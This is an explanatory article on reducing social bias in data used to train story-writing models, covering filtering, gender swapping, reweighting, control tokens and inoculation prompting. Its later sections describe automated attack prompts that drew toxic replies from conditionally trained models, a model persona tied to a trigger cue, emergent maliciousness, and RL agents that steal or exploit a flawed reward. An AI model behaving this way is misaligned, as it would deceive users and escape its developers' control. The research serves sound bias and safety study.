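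The researchers started with 97 keywords for groups defined by religion, nationality, disability and seven other attributes. Many of the keywords have other meanings. "Blind" can also describe a date, and "Asian" a cuisine. Mixtral, an openly available language model, classified 1,000 sentences for each keyword, and the researchers used its labels to train a much smaller model to tell the meanings apart. The small model's agreement with Mixtral was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59), but human annotators did not agree with one another much more.

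A second small model classified each sentence's regard for the group as positive, neutral or negative. It was also trained on Mixtral's labels, and scored an F1 of 0.91 on a test set that the researchers had checked with Mixtral models. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the labels match people's judgements.

Udagawa and colleagues ran both models on sentences from 3 million English web documents, using up to 100,000 sentences per group. Over 20% of the sentences about white people were negative, the largest share among the races and ethnicities. The researchers then discarded negative sentences at random until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about any group. The probability of "supremacist" appearing in a sentence about white people fell to 19% of its former value, and that of "racists" fell to 18%. In sentences about Arabs, the probability of "terrorist" fell to 46%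 and that of "assaults" to 26%, while positive words such as "generosity" became up to 12% more likely.

A 1% cap is severe. If 200 of 1,000 passages about a group are negative, the number n that can stay has to satisfy

n / (800 + n) ≤ 0.01

so the cap keeps 8 negative passages and discards 192. The total shrinks to 808. A word that appears only in the other 800 passages becomes 1,000/808, or 1.24, times as frequent although nobody has added a sentence. This is why "generosity" could rise. A word that appears only in negative passages would fall to about 5% of its former frequency. "Terrorist" fell much less, so many of the sentences that contained it must have had a neutral or positive label.

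The discarded passages can include true accounts of injustice. The words most typical of negative sentences about Black people included "fatally", "cops", "shot" and "falsely", which suggests that many of these sentences reported police killings and false accusations. Mixtral was told to judge the regard shown to the person, so sympathetic reports about victims should not have counted as negative, but apparently some did. Reports about perpetrators can be discarded even when the label is right. The paper's example of a sentence to thin out is a report of three white men who made racist comments while assaulting someone.

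If 50 of the 200 negative passages are true accounts of injustice, the cap will leave about two of them. A story corpus could lose most of its passages about slaveholders' cruelty this way. A developer could instead keep all 200 passages and give each a weight of 0.04, so that together they have the same influence as eight passages at full weight. Raising the cap to 10% would keep 88 of them. A developer could also exempt passages in which a member of the group is the victim from the cap, using labels for who acts and who is acted upon, which researchers have already applied to fairy tales.

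Udagawa and colleagues did not pretrain a model on the balanced text, because of the cost, so their percentages describe only the text, and a model might not change to the same extent. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared 25 models with about a billion parameters, each pretrained on a different mixture of mostly web text. They measured how often a model preferred a stereotypical sentence to its opposite, where 50% means no preference. As the share of one web collection rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, the scores on one test were 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%. This shows that changing the proportions of a corpus can affect bias unpredictably, but it does not refute the cap, because nobody had designed these mixtures to balance the portrayal of groups.

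### Copies with the roles swapped

Counterfactual stories can add heroines that a corpus lacks. The method began with single sentences. According to *It's All in the Name* (2019), Lu and colleagues proposed in 2018 to swap the words in 124 gendered pairs, such as "man" and "woman", and to train on the original and swapped text together. The training text would then contain "the woman cleaned the kitchen" and "the man cleaned the kitchen" equally often.

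The same method works on plots. In the corpus described earlier, men carry out 60 rescues in 6,000 events and women 5 in 3,000, an odds ratio of about 6. After the developer adds a gender-swapped copy of every tale, men and women each have 65 rescues in 9,000 events, and the ratio is exactly 1. The ratio also becomes 1 for every other type of event and for any sequence of events, so nobody has to find out which plots are biased. Swapping also corrects the representation bias, since women and men now have equal numbers of events.

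But swapping the characters' genders adds no new plots. Someone still waits to be rescued, and beauty still wins a spouse. A story that portrays hill people as thieves still does so after the swap, and unlike men or women, hill people have no obvious counterpart to replace them.

Chance, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, tested gender swapping on FairytaleQA, a collection of 278 tales with 10,580 questions for schoolchildren. They swapped the tales, questions and answers in three ways. The first used a fixed dictionary of word pairs, and the second had GPT-3.5 rewrite the text. The third was a hybrid in which GPT-3.5 supplied the counterpart of each new noun and a program stored the pair for later use. Names stayed the same, so Cinderella was still called Cinderella but became "he".

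The researchers then trained T5, a small language model, to answer the questions, and tested it on tales left out of the training. The table shows how closely its answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training tales | Original test tales | Dictionary swap | GPT-3.5 rewrite | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Swapped | 64.6 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 63.4 |
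| Half of each | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| All of both | 64.8 | 64.6 | 63.2 | 63.1 |

The model trained on the original tales did slightly worse on swapped ones, which Chance and colleagues attribute to learned stereotypes. Training on equal parts original and swapped tales removed the difference for the dictionary swap, with almost no loss of performance on the original tales. However, the differences are small, and a second model, BART, did slightly better on the dictionary-swapped tales than on the originals even when it was trained only on originals. Some of the drop for the hybrid swap may also come from garbled text. Its program split "didn't" in two, and GPT-3.5 produced "dida" as the opposite gender of "didn".

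These scores measure how well a model understands tales, not what it writes. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 wrote new tales inspired by passages from the original or gender-swapped versions. One annotator gave each tale in 30 pairs a score out of 6. Tales based on original passages averaged 4.93, and those based on swapped passages averaged 5.67. Stereotypes accounted for less than a quarter of this difference. The largest part came from fewer lapses in logic, and there is no obvious reason why swapping genders would prevent those. The test also changed only the prompt, so it doesn't directly measure the effects of training.

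### Models pretrained on swapped text

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers pretrained small models on about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles, transcripts of speech to children, and Wikipedia. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped, which enlarged the corpus by 59%. Bias normally grew during training, but the copies largely prevented this. The model learned some grammar more slowly, then almost caught up. Adding the same number of unchanged sentences instead hurt performance just as much but reduced bias only slightly, so the benefit came mainly from the swapping.

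Bias fell further, and performance improved slightly, when a language model rewrote the corpus with random changes to characters' race and gender. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) reported a similar result for a larger model, FairBERTa, which became fairer without doing worse on other tasks.

These models fill in missing words and do not write stories, and the tests measured only which of two sentences the models scored higher. A developer of a story corpus would also have to swap the characters' genders across whole stories, not sentence by sentence. A model trained on "The son fought the pedlar" followed by "The daughter fought the pedlar" would learn to repeat each event with a different character.

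Swapping can also affect groups it was not meant to affect. For *When Debiasing Backfires* (2026), Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues pretrained small models on Wikipedia after replacing mentions of a group with mentions of its counterpart. Exchanging the genders reduced GPT-2's stereotyping of all six groups they tested, including Black people and Muslims. But exchanging the races made another model stereotype Christians more, and exchanging the religions made GPT-2 stereotype Muslims more. The researchers replaced the mentions instead of adding swapped copies, and replacement reverses a skew without balancing it.

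Some of these side effects may be due to chance, since Zheng and colleagues trained each model only once. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Overall scores on one bias test varied by about 4 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. A developer needs to train several models on each version of the corpus to tell whether a swap has harmed another group.

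### Where a swap breaks the plot

Swapping words can introduce errors even in single sentences. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports errors in 22 of 500 sentences (4.4%), most of them mismatched pronouns. At that rate, a 100-sentence story would average four or five sentences with errors.

Swapping genders can also make a story's events impossible even when every sentence is grammatical. If a queen who longs for a child becomes a king, for example, the king will later give birth. A checking prompt in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) lists "The man is pregnant" as an invalid swap. For their book *Gender Swapped Fairy Tales*, Karrie Fransman and Jonathan Plackett ran 12 fairy tales through a gender-swapping program and left such oddities in. In their "Jacqueline and the Beanstalk", a rooster lays the golden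 eggs, according to Publishers Weekly's review. These changes are charming in a picture book and harmless in a few tales among thousands, but a model trained on enough of them could learn less about animals.

Swapping characters' genders can also conflict with historical law. In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, the Bennet daughters need to marry because their father's estate can pass only to a male heir. If a program swaps every gendered word, five sons stand to lose an estate that can pass only to a woman. The plot still makes sense, but it misrepresents English inheritance law of the time. If the program swaps only the family's genders and leaves the law alone, any of the sons could inherit, so they no longer need to marry. Swapping the gender of real people raises the same difficulty. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models interpret pronouns, treats a swap as invalid if it changes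 the gender of a historical person.

Stories about a heroine disguised as a man are even harder to swap. In the Chinese legend, Mulan dresses as a man to take her father's place in an army that excludes women. If a developer changes only Mulan's gender, a son goes to war as a man, and the disguise, the danger of discovery and the point of the story disappear. Swapping every character's gender produces a man who dresses as a woman to join an army of women, which works as fantasy but is no longer about a barrier that real women faced. Since such stories already show a woman doing what her society reserved for men, a developer has little reason to swap them.

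A language model could in principle recognise these cases, but it can also restore the stereotype. Chance and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes changed the plot to suit the new gender. In one tale, the original hero went to war, but the heroine who replaced him did not. One of the researchers checked 50 rewritten samples and gave their storylines a perfect average score for consistency, so a small check can miss the problem. Newer models would probably follow the instruction better, but a developer can easily test this by comparing the events in the two versions.

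### How OpenAI reweighted its images

The best-known case of reweighting a training set after filtering involves DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. In 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on filtered images sometimes drew fewer women. When asked for "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered images drew mostly men, and the one trained on filtered images drew almost only men.

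The shift was confirmed in the captions, where the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested this happened because the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and because the classifiers that chose what to delete may have been biased.

OpenAI explained its remedy with cats and dogs. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, and doubling the loss on every dog picture restores the balance. To do this without listing every category by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set the weight to

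w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the unfiltered set, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple so that it would detect broad categories the filter had made less common, rather than learn the filter's exact rule, as a powerful classifier might have. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values.

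A developer could apply the same formula to stories, using a classifier to compare the corpus before and after filtering. If a filter had removed many tales with hill people, the remaining tales with them would get higher weights.

For DALL·E 3, the next version, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied more on narrow ones, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). In early trials, the people in the generated images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI addressed this through the prompts rather than the training data, by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to vague prompts. Slyman, Lee and colleagues' *FairDeDup* (2024) examines whether another kind of data cleaning, the removal of near-duplicate images, also affects social bias.

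### What should the balance be?

Any weight implies a target, since

w = target share / current share

OpenAI reweighted DALL·E 2's filtered training data to match the unfiltered dataset, in which chief executives were already mostly men. This removed the bias that filtering had added but kept the original bias. A developer who wants to correct bias in the original stories has to choose a different target.

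Equal shares are the simplest choice. Adding swapped copies produces them automatically for two genders, but they are harder to achieve for many groups of different sizes. If a corpus of 10,000 tales features 20 peoples and each is to have 5% of the total, the twelve tales with hill people would need a weight of about 42. A model trained on the same twelve tales 42 times may memorize them, as Li and colleagues' results on overfitting suggest. OpenAI found a similar effect in its image models, where the pictures they copied all had many near-duplicates in the training data. Writing or finding more tales about hill people would be better than repeating the same ones.

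Population shares avoid such large weights, but the developer has to choose a population, such as the readers' country today, the country where the story is set, or the whole world. Matching the labour market would also teach the model that most chief executives are men, and fictional roles such as dragon slayer have no labour statistics to match. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI chose to show a broad range of people and acknowledged that the result might not match the make-up of any actual culture.

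A story's setting sometimes determines its characters' gender. A warship of 1805 has an almost entirely male crew, and a convent has nuns. But a setting usually fixes fewer roles than tradition does. The law in *Pride and Prejudice* prevents the daughters from inheriting, but it doesn't require any of them to be silly. Nothing in the miller's tale prevents the daughter from following the cart tracks. A developer could leave the sailors and nuns as they are and aim for equal shares of men and women among the trackers, rescuers and fools whose gender the setting doesn't determine. This requires a judgement about each tale, and readers will not always agree.

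Regard needs a separate target. A 1% cap on negative passages sets the same limit for every group, whatever its members do in the stories. To meet that cap in a collection of memoirs by people who escaped slavery, a developer would have to discard most of the passages about the slaveholders.

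## Can a model train on a story that is marked as bad?

Down-weighting a biased story also reduces what a model learns from its dialogue, vocabulary and setting. Labelling the story as bad with a control tag can avoid this loss, because the story keeps its full weight. Most experiments with such tags used web text and measured toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. The experiment closest to stories and stereotypes used fantasy dialogue.

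### How conditional training works

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested control tags on 1.95 million documents from the Pile. Their method, conditional training, has four steps:

1. A program splits each document into sentences, and a toxicity classifier called Detoxify scores each one.
2. The program puts a "good" token before every sentence with an acceptable score and a "bad" token before the others.
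3. The model trains on all of the text, including the tokens, with the ordinary loss.
4. To generate text, the developer starts with the "good" token and prevents the model from writing either token itself.

The model thus learns one set of probabilities for text that follows "good" and another for text that follows "bad". Marking single sentences worked much better than marking whole documents. A sentence counted as bad if Detoxify rated it more than about 0.06% likely to be toxic, so many of the "bad" sentences were probably harmless.

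The model was small, with 124 million parameters, and was trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 short texts with it. Their average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model trained on the same documents. The researchers used Detoxify to score both these texts and the training data, so the test could not reveal any toxicity that Detoxify misses.

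For comparison, the researchers also deleted the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest to keep the number of training tokens the same. This lowered toxicity too, but by less than marking did. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel, the model trained with marks did slightly better than the ordinary model, and the one trained on filtered text did worse. After further training on eight language tasks, the average scores were 72.1 for the ordinary model, 71.4 with marks and 71.0 with removal, and repeated runs varied by about half a point. One drawback of the marks was that the model used a somewhat narrower range of words, which matters more for stories than for most other text.

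Adding the marks later was less effective. Korbak and colleagues trained models without marks for the first 50% or 90% of training, then used marks for the rest. Both ended up more toxic than the model trained with marks from the start, although even 10% of training is far more than fine-tuning usually gets.

The researchers left a random 1% of sentences unmarked because ordinary text has no marks, and a model trained only on marked text may handle it badly. This slightly improved the model's general ability and barely affected toxicity. Developers may be able to leave more of the data unmarked. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results on toxicity with its PaLM 2 model by marking only a fraction of the training data.

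### One hundred rescues

Suppose that a corpus contains 100 rescue scenes, 70 with a male rescuer and 30 with a female one. A classifier marks 50 of the 70 scenes with male rescuers as bad, because the woman in them does nothing but weep and wait. A model that learned these patterns perfectly would write male rescuers at the following rates:

| Start of the text | Scenes the model imitates | Male rescuers |
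|---|---|---|
| "Good" token | 20 with men, 30 with women | 40% |
| "Bad" token | 50 with men | 100% |
| No token | 70 with men, 30 with women | 70% |

Removing the 50 bad scenes would also give 40%. Bayes' rule explains why:

P(scene | good) = P(scene) × P(good | scene) / P(good)

If the classifier always gives the same scene the same mark, P(good | scene) is either 1 or 0. The formula then describes the corpus with the bad scenes deleted and the probabilities of the others scaled up to sum to 1. But a model trained with marks still learns from all 100 scenes, including the 50 that removal would delete, and can use their language about horses, storms and arguments when it writes good scenes.

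Marking can also overcorrect. In the example, the male share falls from 70% to 40%, below half, even though every mark may be justified. Marking only 40 scenes would leave 30 with men and 30 with women. A developer therefore has to count the scenes that remain under "good" as well as judge each one.

The same arithmetic limits how much marking helps coverage. In the earlier example, twelve of ten thousand tales mention hill people, and a filter flags eight of them because somebody calls hill people thieves. If the developer marks the eight as bad instead of deleting them, the model still trains on all twelve. But when asked for a good tale, it will write about hill people almost as rarely as if the eight had been deleted, and it will avoid the plot in which the accuser turns out to be wrong.

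Marking sentences instead of whole tales would confine the "bad" token to the accusation itself. But a model restricted to "good" sentences could not write a new story in which a miller shouts the accusation, even if he later apologised. A separate token for prejudice that a character voices and the story doesn't endorse might solve this, if the classifier can recognise such passages. Removing both endorsed and unendorsed prejudice from the training data would make it hard to allow one and forbid the other because, as Rathi and Radford point out, a model can learn to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, but not one kind of unfamiliar text from another.

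### Four marks for fantasy dialogue

Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Queens are Powerful too*, used control tokens to reduce gender bias in dialogue from LIGHT, a text adventure set in a fantasy world. Paid online workers had invented its characters and then played them in conversation. LIGHT had 1.6 times as many male characters as female ones, and 73% of the gendered words in the dialogue were male.

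A program checked whether each line of dialogue contained any female words, such as "queen", and any male words, such as "king". Each of the four combinations got its own token. In the test data, 61% of the lines had neither kind of word, 27% had only male words, 8% only female words and 5% both.

A model trained without the tokens exaggerated the skew. Even where the gendered words in the human reply were all female, almost 78% of those in the model's replies were male. In one conversation, it gave its name as Abigail and added, "i am the king of this kingdom." The best model combined the tokens with gender-swapped copies and new dialogue featuring more women. In the same conversation, it replied, "i am the queen's daughter!" Changing the token greatly changed the gendered words in the model's replies but barely affected how closely the replies matched the human ones. When the model was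 given the token for no gendered words, people found it as engaging as the original. A classifier rated 10.4% of the best model's lines as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the original model and 13.0% for the human players.

These tokens record only whether a text contains gendered words, so they can miss stereotypes. One girl's description in LIGHT includes the sentence "I regularly clean and cook dinner", which has no gendered words and would count as neutral. The word lists also omit "hag" and "wench", which are common in the game. A developer who always chose the neutral token would get stories without kings or queens. Dinan and colleagues suggest that a classifier for sexism could assign the tokens instead, which would be better suited to a story corpus.

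### Warnings inside the text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined marks with rewriting on a much larger scale. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, mainly on educational web pages. Two classifiers scored each page from 0 to 5, and the higher score counted. The score determined what the researchers made from the page:

| Score | Examples from the scoring guide | Text made from it |
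|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing inappropriate | None; the page stays as it is |
| 1 to 3 | Mild swearing (1), minor personal insults (2), stereotypes or moderate violence (3) | A rewrite that explains why the content is sensitive |
| 4 to 5 | Slurs (4), hate speech or threats (5) | A dialogue in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and an essay on the moral |

Unlike the scale Pleias used to decide on content warnings for historical texts, this guide does not separate mentioning a prejudice from promoting it, so both versions of the miller's tale would probably score 3. Some of the classifiers the team rejected made stranger mistakes. One gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm", apparently because it jokes about the sun. Another gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

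The team also inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random places in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Safe text never contained it. A model trained this way has to predict when the token will appear, so it learns to estimate whether the current passage is unsafe:

P(token comes next) ≈ 0.05 × P(passage is unsafe | text so far)

If the text so far suggests an 80% chance that the passage is unsafe, the token should have a probability of about 4%. The researchers also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% worked best.

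Their decoding method, SafeBeam, uses this estimate. At each step, it extends several candidate texts by one token and checks how likely the warning token is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and keeps the most fluent of the rest. Korbak and colleagues' method prompts the model for good text at the start, whereas SafeBeam checks at every step. It could therefore steer a story away from a stereotype halfway through the plot, but only if the classifier had marked such plots in the training data.

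### What each treatment contributed

Maini and colleagues measured each model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which it complied. Before any post-training, the rate was 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for the treated one. Training the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests brought both rates close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful but can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the rates after this fine-tuning, as the researchers added one treatment after another.

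| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Untreated web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Removal alone made the model slightly more compliant than no treatment. Adding the rewritten passages lowered compliance by 10.2 points compared with removal, and the warning tokens and SafeBeam, added last, together lowered it by another 11.6 points. These figures depend on the order in which the treatments were added, so the tokens might have helped more or less without the others. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average score was 42.8% with untreated text and 42.9% with the rewritten passages, refusals and moral essays, so these treatments did not reduce general ability.

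However, the experiment tested how the model responded to harmful requests, not whether it wrote stereotypes. A parent who asks for a bedtime story makes a harmless request that the model should grant, so a model that has learned to refuse more harmful requests may still write about a heroine who weeps under an oak. The poor result for removal may not apply to stereotypes either, since a model can fail to refuse simply because it has seen few examples of what to refuse. The finding most relevant to stories is that the model could use the warning tokens to avoid a kind of text it had trained on. Whether this works for a skew in plots is unknown.

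### Naming the source instead of judging the text

A mark can record where a text came from without judging it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the address of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The model trained to predict only the document, not the address. For the last 10% of pretraining, the researchers left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. A model trained without this last stage averaged 50.3 on tests with no addresses, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training and 56.7 for the full method. At 1.6 billion parameters, a model trained with the full method matched an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

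Starting a model's output with Wikipedia's web address made the output less toxic, as measured by Detoxify. This worked even for an ordinary model, but the effect was larger for the model trained with addresses. Part of the reason is presumably that encyclopedia articles contain few insults, so this is a weaker result than getting a model to write polite fiction would be.

The developer of a story corpus could instead put the year, country and genre before each story. Nobody would have to decide whether a tale from 1812 was bad, and a model might learn that certain prejudices were typical of that period. If asked for a story from 2015, it would imitate stories from that year, including their stereotypes. The developer could also put an invented source in the prompt. Gao and colleagues improved their model's scores on common-knowledge questions by starting the prompts with made-up web addresses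 such as factquizmaster.com.

Random codes sped up training just as well as the addresses, as long as all documents from a site had the same code, so the addresses didn't need to be meaningful. Short topic labels written by a language model worked about as well, but producing them took roughly as much computing time as the training itself.

### When to start marking

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) repeated the Safety Pretraining experiment but varied when they introduced the treated material. Their models trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the treated material from the start, and two others received it after training only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run. A fourth trained on safe text throughout.

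The best time to start depended on the decoding method. With ordinary decoding, the safest models before post-training were those that started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the least safe was the one trained only on safe text. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning worked best. Starting early also made it easier to tell safe from unsafe text using the model's internal numbers, especially when the data included warning tokens. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% was best for ordinary decoding, and starting from the beginning was still best for SafeBeam.

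Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn ordinary language first for the lessons to last, while SafeBeam needs a close link between the token and unsafe text, which takes longer to build. They have not tested this explanation. Models that started earlier also saw more rewritten text and refusals, although seeing more of these did not consistently make models safer. On this evidence, a developer who plans to use the marks when generating stories should include them from the start. A developer who plans to release a model for ordinary use might do better to begin with unflagged stories and add flagged ones later.

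### Instructions that explain the bad examples

A developer who is only fine-tuning a finished model can't go back and mark its pretraining data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer a method for this situation. They insert an instruction to produce the bad behaviour before each bad example, then leave the instruction out when they later use the model.

In the simplest experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics questions, all written in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. The researchers put the instruction before only the Spanish answers, and the model then answered in French.

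Tan and colleagues think the instruction works because it makes the behaviour unsurprising. The model would otherwise have to change its general habits to predict Spanish answers, but the instruction already accounts for the Spanish. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, turns this into a rule for choosing the instruction. The instruction should make the untrained model show the bad trait about as strongly as the training data rewards it, and have little effect on the traits the developer wants.

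For a set of tales with passive heroines, the instruction might be "Write a tale in which the women wait to be rescued." If the model already writes such tales on request, it will learn little about women from them, but it can still learn the tales' language and settings. None of these experiments used stories, and an instruction about one trait sometimes affects another. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also weakened the habit of writing in capitals.

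The wording of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues also studied models that became generally malicious after fine-tuning on computer code with hidden security flaws. An instruction that described the model as malicious, or as writing faulty code, largely prevented this. A meaningless code word did not, and neither did a similar sentence that left out the faults. If the same token precedes every example, the model can't learn from the token alone which feature of the examples it refers to. Korbak and colleagues' tokens acquired a meaning because the training data contained both "good" and "bad" sentences.

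### Asking for the bad kind

The most obvious objection to all these methods is that the model still learns the bad text. In the example of the rescue scenes, anyone who can start a text with the "bad" token gets only male rescuers. Korbak and colleagues also tested attacks that began with the "good" token. Another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke offensive replies and improved them over ten rounds. The worst prompt it found produced an average toxicity of 0.96 in the ordinary model and 0.16 in the one trained with marks. But the replies were still getting worse when the search ended, so a longer one would probably have found worse prompts. A method that penalises the model directly for bad text resisted these attacks better.

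Hiding the token doesn't solve the problem, because other words can have the same effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data that could lead them to identify as Adolf Hitler. The training included an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known person of the 20th century might. None of the models identified as Hitler without the instruction, but they did so 90% of the time with it. Close paraphrases of the instruction also produced high rates.

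*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar results for an invented token that the developers put into instructions late in pretraining. Every cue they tried that contained the token made the model behave worse. The bad behaviour often also came back when they replaced the token with English synonyms or negated the instruction. A user who asked a storytelling model trained this way for "a tale without helpless princesses" might therefore get more of them, although nobody has tested this.

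A story's opening might have the same effect without any instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt recovers more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the training instruction produces. If marked tales mostly begin with a miller and his beautiful daughter, a new tale with that beginning could bring back their plot even after a "good" token. The developer could reduce this risk by including some good tales that begin the same way. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) similarly narrows the triggers by putting the instruction only before examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, or orders not to follow the instruction.

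How much this objection matters depends on who uses the model. A novelist writing a bigoted character benefits from access to the bad kind of text. A company that offers bedtime stories through its own website can add the "good" token to every request and reject attempts to change it. If the company releases the model for others to run, it can't control which token they use.

### Whether the marks survive fine-tuning

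A mark is useful only if the finished model still responds to it. Maini and colleagues compared a model given the marks in pretraining with one given them only in fine-tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the first model and 30% against the second. However, the first model was also given some marked examples while learning to follow instructions, so its result does not depend on pretraining alone. Fine-tuning on school mathematics is also a mild test. Gao and colleagues did not study post-training.

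Commercial chatbots go through much more post-training, and in OLMo 3 post-training changed how often the workers in the model's stories were women. A developer should therefore keep some marked stories in every later stage and test the finished model with "good", with "bad" and with no mark. If all three produce the same share of male rescuers, the model no longer responds to the mark. The test without a mark matters most for a public model, because users won't type a mark they don't know about.

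### What rewriting does to an author's voice

Maini and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to rewrite web pages as podcast scripts, textbook chapters, conversations between parents and children, and other formats for middle-school students. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens, and every sentence had to be safe even out of context.

One published example starts from the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption says that two of the Black victims are still hanging and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about a picture and a parent explains that some people "did very hurtful things to others". The published part of the conversation mentions racism but not Duluth, the year or the souvenirs. The researchers had rejected earlier instructions whose rewrites left out even more. With one,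 the model skipped critical details, and with another, it wrote long disclaimers and still omitted key points.

These losses would be worse in fiction, where the wording is part of what a model should learn. *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* is narrated by a boy with little schooling, and a podcast host's summary would lose his dialect along with the slurs. The rule that each sentence must be safe by itself would spoil stories in which a prejudice turns out to be wrong. The miller could not accuse the pedlar without an immediate correction, so his later apology would have nothing to put right. If one model rewrites stories from many countries and centuries, they will begin to sound alike.

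Replacing only the biased passage would do less damage, and adding a comment would leave the author's words untouched. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares adding comments with removal in models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The developers insert written reflections into selected documents. In one version, they bring the annotated documents back near the end of pretraining and compute the loss only on the reflections, so the original text serves only as context. Developers using a story corpus could similarly add a short note after the narrator's remark about hill people, questioning the claim.

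## How do accounts of bad conduct become negative examples?

A model trained with control tags can still write the bad kind of text for anyone who supplies the "bad" token. A developer who wants the model to avoid such text under any prompt can train against it, using stories of bad conduct as negative examples. Several methods for doing this come from researchers who first used stories to teach good conduct to characters in simple computer games.

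### Rewards taken from stories

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech proposed teaching machines values through stories. They argued that programmers cannot list everything a machine should avoid, but a machine that understood a culture's stories could pick up the values the culture takes for granted. Riedl calls this "machine enculturation" in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016). Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, turned stories into rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns to favor those that earn points.

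Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested the idea in Pharmacy World, a grid with a house, a bank, two places to see a doctor and a pharmacy. An agent that earned points only for bringing home strong drugs would tend to steal them, because stealing takes the fewest steps. Harrison and Riedl diagrammed the events in an honest errand and their required order, which yielded 213 possible stories. Whenever the agent moved on to the next event in one of these stories, it earned 10 points multiplied by the share of the stories that contained the event. It lost 1 point for anything else. After training for 200,000 runs, the agent saw a doctor, withdrew money, bought the drugs and went home. If both doctors failed to give it a prescription, it bought weaker drugs instead of stealing the strong ones.

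The stories contained no thieves, so the agent had no negative examples. It lost one point for stealing, the same as for any other step that was not in the stories. Riedl said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal".

A second experiment, *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), used 60 short accounts by online workers of how a bank robbery might go, with John as the robber and Sally as the teller. The agent earned up to 2 points for each action that moved the plot forward and lost 1 for any other. Without the stories, an agent that earned points only for reaching an ending had the police arrest John before he took any money. With the stories, the agent acted out the robbery. In one version, the program matched actions to events poorly, and the agent could earn points for many different events by having John show Sally his gun.

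According to Georgia Tech's announcement of the project (2016), Quixote earns rewards for acting like a story's protagonist rather than its antagonist. But the system rewarded whatever the stories described, and in these stories the protagonist was the robber. To learn from accounts of bad conduct, a program needs labels that identify the conduct as bad.

### A comic that comes with labels

*Goofus and Gallant* is an American children's comic that dates from the 1940s and appears in the magazine *Highlights*. It shows two boys in the same everyday situations, where Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so every panel is already labelled.

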